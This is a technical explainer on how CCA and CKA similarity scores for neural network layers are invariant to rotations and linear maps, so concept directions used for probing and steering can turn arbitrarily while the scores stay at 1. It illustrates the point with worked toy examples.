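# What CCA and CKA cannot see: invariance classes and the rotation of concept directions

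## What do CCA and CKA compare, and what is a concept direction?

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) measure how similar two neural network layers are, whether the layers belong to the same network or to different ones. A neural network passes its input, such as an image or a sentence, through a series of layers. Each layer turns what it receives into a list of numbers, called its activations, with one for each of its units (or neurons). CCA and CKA each compare the activations of two layers on the same inputs and return a single number between 0 and 1, where 1 means a perfect match.

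Researchers also look for the direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to one concept, such as whether a statement is true or whether a review is positive. They use that direction to read the concept or to push the model towards it. This work overlaps with similarity comparisons when somebody takes a high similarity score between two layers as a sign that a concept has the same direction in both.

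*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) credits CCA to a 1936 work by Hotelling. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) brought it to deep networks. CCA can compare two networks of identical design trained from different random starting points, even though their units do not match one to one. Raghu and colleagues used it to compare layers at different moments of training and found that the layers nearest the input settle first. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) then compared groups of separately trained image classifiers. Networks that had learned from correct labels resembled one another more in their later layers than networks that had memorised random labels did.

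*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed CKA for the same purpose and tested whether similarity measures could match a layer to its counterpart in another network. Among ten image classifiers with the same architecture, CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, while the version of CCA described below did so 10.6% of the time. CKA remains one of the most widely used similarity measures.

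### The activation matrix

We can record one layer's activations on n examples in an activation matrix X, with n rows, one per example, and p columns, one per unit. Each row is the layer's whole response to one example, a point in a p-dimensional space called the activation space. Each column contains one unit's responses to all n examples.

Both measures require centring the data before the comparison, which means subtracting each column's mean so that every column averages zero. This removes any constant offset, so if a unit's activations all rise by 10, the centred matrix doesn't change.

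A layer with two units and a dataset of four examples are enough to show the arithmetic. Two concepts, a and b, are each present in half of the examples. Unit 1 is 1 when a is present and −1 when it is absent, and unit 2 does the same for b.

| Example | Concepts present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and b | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | a | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | b | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | neither | −1 | −1 |

Both columns already have mean zero. The four examples lie at the corners of a square in activation space, with concept a along axis 1 and concept b along axis 2.

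### Concept directions and how to estimate them

A concept direction is a vector w in a layer's activation space that can be used to read a concept or change it. To read the concept, one projects each example onto w by multiplying each activation by the matching entry of w and adding up the products. To change it, one adds a multiple of w to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering. In language models, the activations usually come from the residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output and which typically has several thousand dimensions.

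The simplest estimate of a concept direction is the difference in means. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave language models short true and false statements, such as which country a city is in, and subtracted the average activation over the false statements from the average over the true ones. In the four-example layer, the examples with concept a average (1, 0) and those without it average (−1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0), which points along axis 1. The same calculation for b gives (0, 2).

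The other common estimate comes from a probe, a linear classifier or regression that researchers train to read the concept from the activations. Its weight vector has one entry per unit, so it is also a direction in activation space. It agrees with the difference in means in the four-example layer, but it can differ in other cases because a probe can give weight to a unit just to cancel noise. Suppose the two classes have different means on unit 1 but the same mean on unit 2, and within each class both units have variance 1 and covariance 0.5. The difference in means points along (1, 0). The direction that separates the classes best is the Fisher discriminant, which multiplies the difference in means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. Here it points along (2, −1), about 27 degrees away. Unit 2 gets a negative weight because subtracting some of it removes noise that it shares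 with unit 1.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a continuous family of directions between these two estimates and tested each for reading and for steering in three language models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that steered best were closer to the difference in means than the best probe was. Which direction counts as a concept's direction at a layer therefore depends partly on its intended use.

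The estimated direction also depends on the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports training each probe five times on overlapping portions of the same data. It compares the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, which is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the least similar pair of the five versions, the median cosine for probe weights was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in another, compared with 0.99 for the difference in means.

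Differences in means are not always that stable. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, estimated a sentiment direction twice at the same layer, from two separate sets of topics. For Yoruba text in a small Gemma model, the two estimates had an average cosine of only 0.101, although a probe at that layer classified sentiment with 62.5% accuracy (chance is 50%). A concept can thus be readable at a layer while its estimated direction is mostly noise. Such noise can also produce a low cosine between the directions at two layers, so it has to be ruled out before concluding that the concept has moved.

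### Directions have p numbers, concept scores have n

Projecting all the examples onto w gives the vector Xw, whose entries are the concept scores. In the four-example layer, the direction for a is (1, 0) and its scores are (1, 1, −1, −1). The direction has one entry for each of the layer's two units, and the score vector has one for each of the four examples. In a real model, w might have 4,000 entries and Xw 2,000. The vector w is in activation space, while Xw is in example space, where each axis is an example.

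The two are easy to confuse because the field's terminology is ambiguous. Morcos and colleagues note in a footnote that "activation vector" can mean one unit's outputs over the whole dataset or all units' outputs on one input. Like Raghu and colleagues, they use the first meaning. A unit is then a vector in example space, and a layer is the subspace its units span, which consists of every pattern of scores that some weighting of the units can produce.

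Two layers given the same examples share an example space, whatever their widths, but their activation spaces are not directly comparable. Axis 1 of one layer and axis 1 of another are different units, and if the widths differ, the cosine between their directions is not even defined. (The residual stream is a special case, since it keeps its width from layer to layer and each layer only adds to it.) CCA and CKA avoid this problem by using only relations among examples. They can therefore be used across networks, but their results don't include a concept's position in activation space.

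### CCA

Take two centred activation matrices, X and Y, from the same n examples. CCA proceeds as follows.

1. Choose a vector w for the first layer and a vector s for the second so that the scores Xw and Ys correlate as strongly as possible. Call this correlation ρ₁.
2. Choose another pair of vectors in the same way, on condition that each new set of scores has zero correlation with the earlier scores from its own layer. This gives ρ₂.
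3. Repeat until there are as many correlations as the narrower layer has dimensions.
4. Square the correlations and average them.

With p₁ for the width of the narrower layer, the score is

R²_CCA = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_p₁²) / p₁

One first rescales each layer so that it varies equally in all directions. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, then gives all the pairs at once. The vectors w and s are directions in activation space, but the final average discards them and keeps only the correlations.

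Comparing the four-example layer with itself gives two correlations of 1, so the CCA score is 1. Suppose a second layer has the same two units but examples 3 and 4 have swapped places, so that its rows are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). Unit 1 still has the values (1, 1, −1, −1), so the first correlation is 1. The remaining direction is unit 2, which has the values (1, −1, 1, −1) in the original layer and (1, −1, −1, 1) in the new one. These have a correlation of 0, so the CCA score is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. The points still form the same square, but the score has halved because two of the examples have swapped corners.

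Two variants of CCA are common in work on neural networks. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), from Raghu and colleagues, first drops the directions in which a layer hardly varies, usually keeping 99% of the variance, and then applies CCA. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), from Morcos and colleagues, replaces the plain average of the correlations with a weighted average, giving more weight to canonical directions that account for more of the layer's activations.

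### Linear CKA

Kornblith and colleagues define linear CKA by the formula

CKA(X, Y) = ||YᵀX||_F² / (||XᵀX||_F ||YᵀY||_F)

Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and ||M||_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. Each entry of YᵀX is the inner product, over the examples, of a unit in one layer with a unit in the other. The numerator is large when many units in the two layers rise and fall together, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the activations' overall size.

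The same quantity has a second reading. The Gram matrix XXᵀ is an n-by-n table whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product of examples i and j within one layer. It is large and positive if the layer treats the two examples alike, and negative if it puts them on opposite sides. For the four-example layer it looks like this:

| | Ex. 1 | Ex. 2 | Ex. 3 | Ex. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex. 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
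| Ex. 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Ex. 3 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Ex. 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Multiplying the Gram matrices of two layers entry by entry and adding up the products gives ||YᵀX||_F². Linear CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between the two Gram matrices, each treated as a list of n² numbers.

For the four-example layer compared with itself, XᵀX has 4 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere. The numerator is 16 + 16 = 32 and the denominator is √32 × √32 = 32, so CKA is 1. When the layer is compared with the version that has examples 3 and 4 exchanged, the numerator falls to 16 and CKA falls to 0.5. CKA falls because the exchange changes the Gram matrix, putting example 1 opposite example 3 instead of example 4.

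CCA and CKA agree here only because the layer varies equally along both axes. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite both measures in terms of principal components, the successive directions in which a layer varies most. Each component has a pattern of values across the inputs, and both measures add up the squared overlaps between the two layers' patterns. CCA counts every overlap equally, while linear CKA multiplies each overlap by the variances of the two components, so the components with the most variance dominate.

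### Ways of changing a layer

The square in the four-example layer also illustrates several transformations of a layer's activations. A rotation turns the square about its centre, and a reflection flips it over a line. A permutation renumbers the units, which swaps the axes, whereas the exchange above swapped two examples. All three preserve every length and angle, and they and their combinations are called orthogonal transformations. Isotropic scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number, so the square grows or shrinks but remains a square.

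A shear is more drastic. For instance, adding unit 2's activation to unit 1's sends (1, 1) to (2, 1) and (1, −1) to (0, −1), which turns the square into a leaning parallelogram. An invertible linear map can combine any of these changes with unequal stretching, but the result must be reversible, so it cannot flatten the square onto a line. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, lists which measures stay constant under which changes. The CCA score is the same after any invertible linear map, and linear CKA is the same after any orthogonal transformation or isotropic scaling.

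High scores between layers are common in language models. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026), a paper on compressing these models by merging layers, counts the pairs of layers with a CKA of at least 0.8 in thirteen models. Non-neighbouring pairs outnumbered neighbouring ones by between 3.6 and 15.9 to one. The ratio needs care because a model with 48 layers has 47 neighbouring pairs and 1,081 others. One model of that depth had a ratio of 4.35, which means that fewer than a fifth of its distant pairs can have reached the threshold. That still leaves up to about 200 pairs for which a reader might suppose that a concept found at one layer is available in the same form at the other.

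*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) warns against that assumption because two layers can have high CKA and still encode different features. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) studied emotion directions in two language models and raised the practical question of whether a steering vector from one layer still works at another, even where the space as a whole looks stable. In terms of the matrices above, the question is whether a score near 1 between X and Y means that a direction w that reads a concept from X can also be used on Y.

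## Which changes to a layer leave each score exactly the same?

If a similarity score is identical for many different versions of Y, a high score cannot show which version one has, and a direction w that reads a concept from X may fail on some of them. A little linear algebra settles which versions those are. Multiplying X on the right by a p-by-p matrix A transforms the activation space, so that each new unit is a weighted mixture of the old ones. A score s is invariant to a set of such transformations if

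s(XA, YB) = s(X, Y)

for every A and B in the set. A and B need not be the same matrix. The set of all transformations that leave the score unchanged is its invariance class. Centring causes no trouble here, because mixtures of columns that average zero also average zero.

Replacing X with XA moves a concept direction from w to A⁻¹w, where it gives the same concept scores as before, since XA(A⁻¹w) = Xw. If A belongs to a similarity score's invariance class, this move does not change the similarity score.

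### Linear CKA: rotation and uniform rescaling

Linear CKA depends on a layer only through its Gram matrix XXᵀ. An orthogonal matrix Q satisfies QQᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix, so

(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.

Rotating, reflecting or renumbering the units changes no entry of the Gram matrix, so CKA stays the same. Multiplying X by a positive number c multiplies the Gram matrix, and both the numerator and the denominator of CKA, by c², so the factor cancels.

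*Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) sets out the same proof and adds that uneven stretching or shearing generally changes linear CKA. In the four-example layer, doubling unit 1 and comparing the result with the original gives a numerator of 8² + 4² = 80 and a denominator of √32 × √272, about 93.3, so CKA falls from 1 to 0.86.

### CCA: every invertible linear map

The score patterns Xw available to CCA form the column span of X. Replacing X with XA, where A is invertible, doesn't change this span, because any new pattern XAv equals X(Av) and any old pattern Xw equals XA(A⁻¹w). The two spans CCA compares are therefore the same as before, and so are the correlations. In the example above, the CCA score is still 1 after unit 1 is doubled.

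The same result follows from a formula. Let Z_X be a matrix whose columns have length 1, are at right angles to one another and span the same space as the columns of X, and let Z_Y be the equivalent for Y. Then

R²_CCA = ||Z_YᵀZ_X||_F² / p₁

and X enters only through its span. The choice of Z_X makes no difference, because any two such matrices with the same span differ by an orthogonal transformation. As Kornblith and colleagues point out, this gives a general way to turn any score that is invariant to orthogonal transformations into one that is invariant to all invertible linear maps. One replaces X and Y by Z_X and Z_Y before computing it. For layers of equal width, the mean squared CCA score is exactly the linear CKA of Z_X and Z_Y. The replacement, called whitening, is the rescaling step with which CCA begins, and it is the whole difference between the two measures.

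Kornblith and colleagues saw this difference when they repeated their layer-matching test on ten separately trained translation networks. Each sublayer in these networks has a step that multiplies every unit by its own factor. This rescaling left the mean squared CCA scores unchanged, so mean squared CCA picked the right sublayer 87.8% of the time both before and after the step. Linear CKA's accuracy rose from 78.6% before the step to 95.6% after it.

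### Why there is no class in between

It might seem possible to design a compromise: a score that is invariant to rotation and to rescaling of individual units, but not to shears. The singular value decomposition rules this out. It factors every invertible matrix as

A = UDVᵀ

where U and V are orthogonal and D is diagonal with positive entries, so D only stretches or shrinks single axes. If a score is invariant to both kinds of change, the factors drop out one at a time from the right:

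s(XUDVᵀ, Y) = s(XUD, Y) = s(XU, Y) = s(X, Y).

The shear that added unit 2's activation to unit 1's, for instance, is equivalent to a rotation, followed by scaling one axis by 1.618 and the other by 0.618, followed by another rotation. So a measure that is unaffected by rotation must either respond to the relative sizes of different directions, as CKA does, or be unaffected by every invertible linear map, as CCA is.

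### What a score of 1 means

These proofs run from a transformation to an unchanged score. To interpret a score of 1, one needs the converse.

Because linear CKA is a cosine, it reaches 1 only if one Gram matrix is a positive multiple of the other, that is, exactly when YYᵀ = c²XXᵀ for some positive c. For layers of equal width, this means that

Y = cXQ for some orthogonal Q.

This is because cX and Y have the same Gram matrix. If the columns of U are its eigenvectors and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the square roots of its eigenvalues, the singular value decompositions are cX = UΣVᵀ and Y = UΣWᵀ, with V and W orthogonal. Setting Q = VWᵀ gives cXQ = UΣVᵀVWᵀ = UΣWᵀ = Y. If one layer is narrower, adding columns of zeros to it makes the widths equal without changing its Gram matrix, so the same argument applies.

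For CCA, suppose that both layers have width p and full rank, meaning that no unit is a linear combination of the others. An average of squared correlations is 1 only if all of them are 1. Two centred vectors with a correlation of 1 are positive multiples of each other, so each of the p score patterns that CCA picks from X also belongs to the span of Y. The p patterns are at right angles, so they span everything that either layer can produce, and the two spans coincide. Every column of Y is then a mixture of columns of X, which gives

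Y = XA for some square matrix A.

Since Y has rank p, A must be invertible.

This conclusion is weaker when the layers have different widths. The score averages over the dimensions of the narrower layer, so it reaches 1 whenever the wider layer can reproduce every pattern in the narrower one, no matter how much other information the wider layer contains.

Both converses imply that if a direction w reads a concept from X, some direction in Y gives the same concept scores up to a constant factor, but that direction need not be w. It is A⁻¹w when Y = XA, and Qᵀw when Y = cXQ, where Q can be any rotation.

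Real layers rarely score exactly 1, but for linear CKA the converse still holds approximately when the score is close to 1. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that, in this case, one overall rescaling and one orthogonal map bring one layer's activations close to the other's. The gap between the score and 1 bounds the error for the layer as a whole, but not for each direction separately.

### How the classes nest

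Every permutation is an orthogonal transformation, and every orthogonal transformation is an invertible linear map. Isotropic scaling is also an invertible linear map, but it is not orthogonal unless the scaling factor is 1. A score that is invariant to a larger class is also invariant to every class inside it, so it distinguishes fewer pairs of layers.

The classes differ greatly in size. A layer with p units has a finite number of permutations, while an orthogonal transformation has p(p − 1)/2 continuous parameters and an invertible linear map has p². For a residual stream of 4,000 dimensions, that is about 8 million parameters for an orthogonal transformation and 16 million for an invertible linear map.

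Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, turned this hierarchy into a recipe for building measures. One first declares which layers count as equivalent by choosing a group of transformations, and treats X and Y as the same whenever some T in the group gives X = YT. "Group" has its mathematical meaning here: the set contains the transformation that changes nothing, and it contains the inverse of each member and the combination of any two. The distance between two layers is then whatever gap remains after the best alignment:

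d(X, Y) = the minimum of ||X − YT||_F over all T in the group.

This distance is zero exactly when the layers are equivalent. Every T must also preserve lengths, so the group must consist of orthogonal transformations. With permutations alone, the calculation pairs the units of one layer with those of the other. With all orthogonal transformations and centred data, it gives the Procrustes distance. Invertible linear maps do not generally preserve lengths, but whitening both layers before aligning them orthogonally has the same effect as allowing such maps, and gives a form of CCA. Partial whitening gives a continuous range of measures between the Procrustes distance and CCA.

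Measures built this way obey the triangle inequality, so if X is close to Y and Y is close to Z, X cannot be far from Z. Clustering methods often rely on this. One minus the average canonical correlation, a common way to turn CCA into a distance, can violate the inequality. Williams and colleagues found violations for 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions and for 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs of image networks at their first layer. Using the angle whose cosine is the score fixes this for both the average canonical correlation and CKA.

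### SVCCA, PWCCA and Procrustes distance

The variants of CCA have different invariance classes from CCA. In the table below, the first four rows follow Kornblith and colleagues, and the Procrustes distance row follows the survey by Klabunde and colleagues.

| Measure | Any invertible linear map | Orthogonal transformations | Isotropic scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
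| SVCCA | Unchanged only if the retained subspace stays the same | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| PWCCA | Changes | Changes | Unchanged |
| Linear CKA | Changes | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Procrustes distance | Changes | Unchanged | Changes |

An invertible map can change which low-variance directions SVCCA drops. If one unit accounts for 0.5% of a layer's variance and is uncorrelated with the rest, SVCCA can discard it at the usual 99% variance threshold. Multiplying that unit by 10 raises its variance a hundredfold, to about a third of the new total, so SVCCA keeps it.

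PWCCA weights each canonical correlation by how strongly its pattern overlaps with the individual units of X, so rescaling a unit of X changes the weights. In the comparison of the four-example layer with the version that swaps examples 3 and 4, the correlations were 1 and 0. PWCCA gives them equal weight and returns 0.5. Tripling unit 1 of the original layer changes the weights to 3 to 1 and raises PWCCA to 0.75, while CCA stays at 0.5. Rotating the layer can also change the weights, because each weight is a sum of absolute overlaps with individual units.

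Papers disagree about which changes leave PWCCA the same. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) describes it as invariant to every invertible linear map, on the grounds that it averages the same correlations as CCA. The claim is right for the case the paper discusses, a layer and a rescaled copy of itself, because all the correlations are then 1 and every weighting gives 1. The claim fails when the correlations differ. Klabunde and colleagues incorrectly list permutations among the changes that affect PWCCA. Its weights are sums over all units, so renumbering the units does not change them.

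Unlike the other scores, Procrustes distance is lower for better matches, with 0 for a perfect match and no fixed maximum. Doubling the activations of both layers doubles the distance, which makes single values hard to interpret. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* reports distances from 632 to 1,471 and, for comparison, the largest possible distance, which averaged 2,599 for the image network ResNet-152. A version that reports an angle instead of a length is also invariant to isotropic scaling.

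### When there are too few examples

The results so far hold for any number of examples. With few examples, though, a score with a large invariance class can fail to distinguish one layer from another. Kornblith and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 1. Let X and Y be n-by-p matrices of rank n, where n is the number of examples and p is the number of units, so p must be at least n. If a score s is invariant to invertible linear maps of its first argument, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z.

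The proof constructs a map from X to Y.

1. The n rows of X are independent vectors in p-dimensional space. Add p − n further rows to complete them to a basis, which gives an invertible p-by-p matrix X′.
2. Complete Y to an invertible matrix Y′ in the same way.
3. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. This matrix is invertible and X′A = Y′. The top n rows of that equation read XA = Y.
4. By invariance, s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

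Centring the data makes each column sum to zero, so the rank is at most n − 1. A layer therefore needs only n − 1 independent units, one fewer than with uncentred data, to produce every pattern of scores that averages zero. If two layers each have 4,000 units and reach this maximum rank on 2,000 examples, all 1,999 canonical correlations between them are 1, whatever the two networks have learned. A probe has the same problem in this setting, because for any labelling of the examples, even a random one, some direction fits it perfectly.

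CCA scores are inflated well before that point. If two layers' activations are independent Gaussian noise, their mean squared CCA score averages p/(n − 1), where p is the width of the wider layer and n is the number of examples. Two such layers with 1,000 units each would score about 0.5 on 2,000 examples.

Theorem 1 does not apply to linear CKA, but too few examples also push its standard version upwards. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for unrelated random matrices, which simplifies to

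CKA ≈ √(p₁ / (p₁ + n + 1)) × √(p₂ / (p₂ + n + 1)).

The CKA score between two unrelated layers approaches 1 as the number of units in each grows far beyond the number of examples. With 4,000 units each and 2,000 examples, the score would be about 0.67. Real activations usually concentrate their variance in far fewer directions than they have units, so they behave like narrower layers and their scores are inflated less.

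The inflation comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrix, where each example is compared with itself. The standard calculation includes these entries, as Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) explain in *Centered Kernel Distance*. They are large and positive in every layer. In a wide layer of random activations, they are much larger than all the other entries, so any two such Gram matrices look alike.

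Debiased CKA removes this source of agreement. Let K and L be the Gram matrices of the two layers with their diagonals set to zero, let kᵢ and lᵢ be the totals of their i-th rows, and let k and l be the totals of all their entries. The corrected measure of overlap is

H(K, L) = [ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + kl / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2Σkᵢlᵢ / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

and debiased CKA is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) H(L, L)). It can be negative, with −1 as its lower limit.

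The four-example layer is small enough to check this by hand. There are only three ways to place four examples on the corners of a square, not counting rotations and reflections. Standard CKA scores these arrangements 1, 0.5 and 0.5 against the original layer, so an arrangement drawn at random scores 0.67 on average. Debiased CKA scores them 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which average exactly 0.

Murphy and colleagues show how much the correction can matter by comparing layers of an image network with brain scans of people who had viewed the same 720 images. Shuffling the scans so that they no longer matched the images hardly lowered standard CKA. Debiased CKA was close to zero for the shuffled scans and positive for some brain regions when the order was correct. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding random noise to language models' activations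 raised standard CKA, while debiased CKA stayed near its original level.

Xiong and colleagues prove that no estimator of CKA, including the debiased one, is free of bias, although H itself is unbiased for a fixed set of units. Sampling units as well as inputs introduces an error in the opposite direction. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, show that CCA and CKA are too low when researchers can record only a few of a brain's neurons. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) finds that the usual debiased estimator can then fall arbitrarily low even for perfectly aligned populations, and offers one that corrects for both kinds of sampling. The error from sampling units matters less for artificial networks, where researchers can record every unit.

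Debiased CKA depends only on the Gram matrices, so, like standard CKA, it is invariant to orthogonal transformations and isotropic scaling. Debiasing guards against spurious similarity, but a layer and its rotated copy still score 1.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) use a safeguard that works for any score. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they repeatedly shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that its examples no longer match those of the other, and recompute the score each time. They treat a high percentile of the shuffled scores as the new zero and rescale the rest of the range so that 1 remains 1. For CCA on layers with more units than examples, every shuffled score equals the original one, which exposes the problem in Theorem 1.

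## How far can concept directions turn while the score stays at 1?

A concept direction can turn by any angle, up to a complete reversal, while CCA and linear CKA both stay at 1. CCA also stays at 1 when two concept directions within a layer move closer together or further apart. Together, four changes to the four-example layer produce both effects. Each multiplies the activation matrix X on the right by a 2-by-2 matrix A. The table gives A and the resulting activations, using 30 degrees for the rotation.

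| | Original | Units swapped | Rotated by 30° | Unit 2 tripled | Sheared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first row | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.87, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| A, second row | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0, 3) | (0, 1) |
| Example 1 (a and b) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.37, 1.37) | (1, 3) | (1, 2) |
| Example 2 (a) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (1.37, −0.37) | (1, −3) | (1, 0) |
| Example 3 (b) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1.37, 0.37) | (−1, 3) | (−1, 0) |
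| Example 4 (neither) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−0.37, −1.37) | (−1, −3) | (−1, −2) |

### Swapping the two units

After the swap, unit 1 carries concept b and unit 2 carries concept a. Swapping the units does not change the Gram matrix, so CKA and CCA are both 1.

The concept directions, however, have each turned by 90 degrees, so each has a cosine of 0 with its original direction. The examples with a now average (0, 1) and the others average (0, −1), so the difference in means for a has changed from (2, 0) to (0, 2). The difference in means for b has changed from (0, 2) to (2, 0).

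Suppose we train a probe for a on the original layer. Its weights are (1, 0), and it predicts that a is present when its score is positive. On the swapped layer its scores are (1, −1, 1, −1), which are right for examples 1 and 4 and wrong for examples 2 and 3, so its accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. The same weights now classify b perfectly, and steering along the old direction for a will change b instead.

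### Rotating by any angle

A rotation by an angle t has the matrix with rows (cos t, sin t) and (−sin t, cos t). It takes the difference in means for a from (2, 0) to (2 cos t, 2 sin t), and the one for b from (0, 2) to (−2 sin t, 2 cos t). Each rotated vector has a cosine of cos t with its original. The two vectors stay at right angles to each other, and CKA and CCA are 1 at every angle.

| Angle t | CKA and CCA | Cosine between old and new direction | Accuracy of the old probe for a |
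|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 30° | 1 | 0.87 | 100% |
| 60° | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 90° | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 120° | 1 | −0.5 | 50% |
| 150° | 1 | −0.87 | 0% |
| 180° | 1 | −1 | 0% |

The accuracy falls in steps because there are only four examples. Up to 45 degrees the old probe makes no mistakes, so a cosine somewhat below 1 does not by itself mean a probe has stopped working. Beyond 135 degrees the probe is wrong every time. At 180 degrees every activation has changed sign, so adding the old *a* direction pushes the layer away from *a*.

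A shared rotation is a single orthogonal transformation, which may be a reflection or permutation, applied to all of a layer's concept directions. It preserves the angles between the directions but can turn some farther than others. Klabunde and colleagues' survey illustrates orthogonal transformations with a two-dimensional example that combines a rotation with a reflection, using the matrix with rows (−0.87, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.87). This matrix turns the four-example layer's direction for a by 150 degrees and its direction for b by only 30. As a result, the old probe for a misclassifies every example, while the one for b still makes no errors.

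In three or more dimensions, a rotation without reflection can also move some concept directions and leave others fixed. For example, rotating a three-unit layer about its third axis moves concepts on the first two axes but not a concept on the third. So even if some concepts turn far between two layers and others barely turn, a single shared rotation may explain all the changes. Ruling that out requires comparing the angles between concept directions in one layer with the same angles in the other.

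### Stretching and shearing

Tripling unit 2, by contrast, lowers CKA even though both concepts stay on their axes. The differences in means are (2, 0) for a and (0, 6) for b, so the second is longer than before but points the same way. CCA stays at 1. For CKA, the diagonal entries of YᵀX are 4 and 12, so the numerator is 16 + 144 = 160. The denominator is √32 × √1,312 = 204.9, and CKA is 0.78.

The shear adds unit 1's activation to unit 2's, so that unit 1 carries a and unit 2 carries a + b. CCA is again 1. The numerator of CKA is 48 and the denominator is √32 × √112 = 59.9, so CKA is 0.80. Both changes lower CKA because they alter the Gram matrix. Here it is, one row per example, for the original layer and the two altered ones:

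| | Original | Unit 2 tripled | Sheared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | (2, 0, 0, −2) | (10, −8, 8, −10) | (5, 1, −1, −5) |
| Example 2 | (0, 2, −2, 0) | (−8, 10, −10, 8) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| Example 3 | (0, −2, 2, 0) | (8, −10, 10, −8) | (−1, −1, 1, 1) |
| Example 4 | (−2, 0, 0, 2) | (−10, 8, −8, 10) | (−5, −1, 1, 5) |

In the sheared layer, the two examples that have concept *a* have mean (1, 1) and the other two have mean (−1, −1), so the difference in means for *a* is (2, 2). The difference for *b* is still (0, 2). The angle between the two directions has fallen from 90 to 45 degrees without changing the CCA score.

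The two changes gave almost the same CKA, 0.78 and 0.80, although one moved neither direction and the other halved the angle between them. So when CKA falls below 1, the size of the drop is a poor guide to how far any direction has moved.

### How directions transform

Two rules cover all of these cases. Suppose Y = XA, and write an example's activations in X as a column vector x. Its activations in Y are then Aᵀx.

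1. For a difference in means, let m₁ be the average activation with the concept and m₀ the average without it. The averages in Y are Aᵀm₁ and Aᵀm₀. The difference d = m₁ − m₀ therefore becomes Aᵀd.
2. Probe weights w become A⁻¹w, the rule already derived from the condition that the concept scores stay the same.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give the same two rules, with A and Aᵀ exchanged because they multiply from the other side. They stress that a mean difference and a probe's weights are different kinds of mathematical object, though software stores both as lists of p numbers. A mean difference is a displacement of activations, while probe weights are a rule for turning activations into a score.

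For an orthogonal matrix Q, the inverse is the transpose, so both rules multiply by Qᵀ and the two estimates turn together. They part company under the shear:

| | Concept a | Concept b | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, original | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 90° |
| Difference in means, sheared | (2, 2) | (0, 2) | 45° |
| Probe weights, original | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° |
| Probe weights, sheared | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | 135° |

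Subtracting unit 1 from unit 2 in the sheared layer gives (1, −1, 1, −1), which is b, and this confirms the last row. So which concept turned depends on how we measure its direction. The shear turned the difference in means for a and the probe weights for b by 45 degrees each, and left the other two directions unchanged.

Stretching can also separate the two estimates if the concept's direction lies between the axes. Only example 1 has the concept "both a and b", whose direction in the original layer is (1, 1) by either estimate. Tripling unit 2 changes the difference in means to a multiple of (1, 3) and the probe weights to a multiple of (3, 1). The two estimates each turn by 27 degrees, in opposite directions.

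Every invertible map preserves the inner product of a concept's probe weights with its mean difference, because (A⁻¹w)ᵀ(Aᵀd) = wᵀd. This inner product is the gap between the probe's average output with the concept and its average output without it. For b, the gap is 2 both before and after the shear. The identity also holds when the probe and the mean difference belong to different concepts. The inner product of b's probe weights with a's mean difference is 0 in both the original and the sheared layer, so the probe still gives no weight to a.

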